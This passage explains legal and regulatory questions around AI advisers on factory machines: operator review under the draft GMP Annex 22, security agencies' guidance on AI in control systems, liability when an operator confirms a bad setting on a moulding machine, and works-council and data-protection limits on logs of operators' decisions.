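The draft is stricter than Article 14 about the people who review a model's output. A manufacturer may test a model less thoroughly if an operator makes the final decision, but it must then treat the operator's review as part of the process. It has to define the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual task, and keep records. Depending on the risk, someone may have to check every output. The manufacturer therefore can't rely on operator confirmation in place of tests without evidence that operators review the output well. Under the draft,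 a model should also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer has to know how well that process performed.

### Security agencies on AI in control systems

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and partner agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. The guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water plants, but its advice also applies to factories. It creates no legal duties.

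The agencies want people to remain responsible for safety and to take part in consequential decisions. They advise against using large language models to make safety decisions. They also want plants to be able to bypass or switch off an AI system without disrupting essential operations. They warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when the AI fails.

The agencies' advice on networks affects the choice of level. They prefer sending data out of the control network to the AI over giving the AI lasting access to that network. A level 2 adviser can work entirely on data sent out, because the operator types in the new values. Levels 3 and 4 need a path back to the controllers, which an attacker could also use. Limits enforced in the control system help protect against an intruder as well as a bad model, provided the intruder can't change them.

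### When the operator confirms a bad proposal

If the model on a moulding machine proposes too high a barrel temperature and the operator confirms it, who is responsible depends mainly on whether the error spoils parts or injures someone.

If a bad setting only wastes material, the plant bears the loss unless its contract with the software supplier provides otherwise. Suppliers often cap their liability or describe the output as advice that the customer must check. A plant that wants protection has to negotiate for it, for example by asking the supplier to guarantee a maximum prediction error for named products.

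The employer can rarely pass the loss on to the operator. German labour courts don't make employees pay for slight negligence, make them pay part of the loss for ordinary negligence, and usually hold them fully liable only for gross negligence or intent. An operator who confirmed a plausible proposal among 200 in a shift would probably owe little or nothing, but one who ignored a clear warning would risk owing more.

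If someone is hurt, the employer's safety duties come first. Under the EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work, employers are responsible for safety in every aspect of the work, and workers' own obligations don't reduce that responsibility. An employer therefore can't meet this duty by having an operator press "confirm". The confirmation log could even count against an employer that gave the operator no time to check proposals.

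Who pays the injured person varies by country. In Germany, statutory accident insurance normally pays, and the worker generally can't sue the employer or a colleague unless that party acted intentionally. The insurer can try to recover its costs from others, such as the company that made the machine.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. It can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult. If the defect was in the AI, both the supplier that developed the AI and the maker that built it into the machine can be liable. A maker can also be liable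 for defects that arise after sale through updates or learning under its control.

The operator's confirmation gives the supplier only limited protection here. If a colleague breathes the formaldehyde, the fact that the operator also made a mistake doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the colleague. If the operator is hurt, a court may reduce the compensation for the operator's own fault, but it would have to decide how careless it was to trust a proposal that the product had presented as good.

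A factory can't use the directive to recover the cost of scrap, because only natural persons can claim compensation under it and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025, so national law governs those claims.

### Logs that can monitor operators

A plant needs a record of what the model proposed, what the screen showed and what the operator did, both to find out who was at fault for a bad setting and to decide whether to give the model more authority. But a log of every acceptance and refusal, with names and times, also shows how fast each person works and how often they reject the model's proposals.

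Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect to represent them, to introduce technical systems designed to monitor their behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long applied this to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. The requirement would almost certainly cover a level 3 system that logs each operator's decisions, as well as test proposals that engineers insert to see who catches them. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Works councils have weaker rights in some other EU countries.

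The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but it doesn't require their consent. An ordinary quality adviser isn't high-risk. But if a supplier added an AI-based "operator reliability score", that function could fall under the Act's high-risk rules from December 2027, because Annex III lists AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as a high-risk use.

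Throughout the EU, a log linked to an identifiable operator is personal data, so data protection law applies to it. The plant needs a lawful purpose and may keep only what that purpose requires. Replacing names with shift numbers may not make the log anonymous, because people at the plant can still tell who ran a given line on a given shift.

An agreement with the works council could let process engineers see individual refusals and the reasons for them, give managers only monthly totals for each product, and forbid using the log for discipline or bonuses. It could also set a date for deleting the names. With these protections, operators could refuse proposals freely, and the log would be better evidence about the model. A medicines plant would have less freedom, because the draft Annex 22 calls for it to monitor how consistently its reviewers perform.
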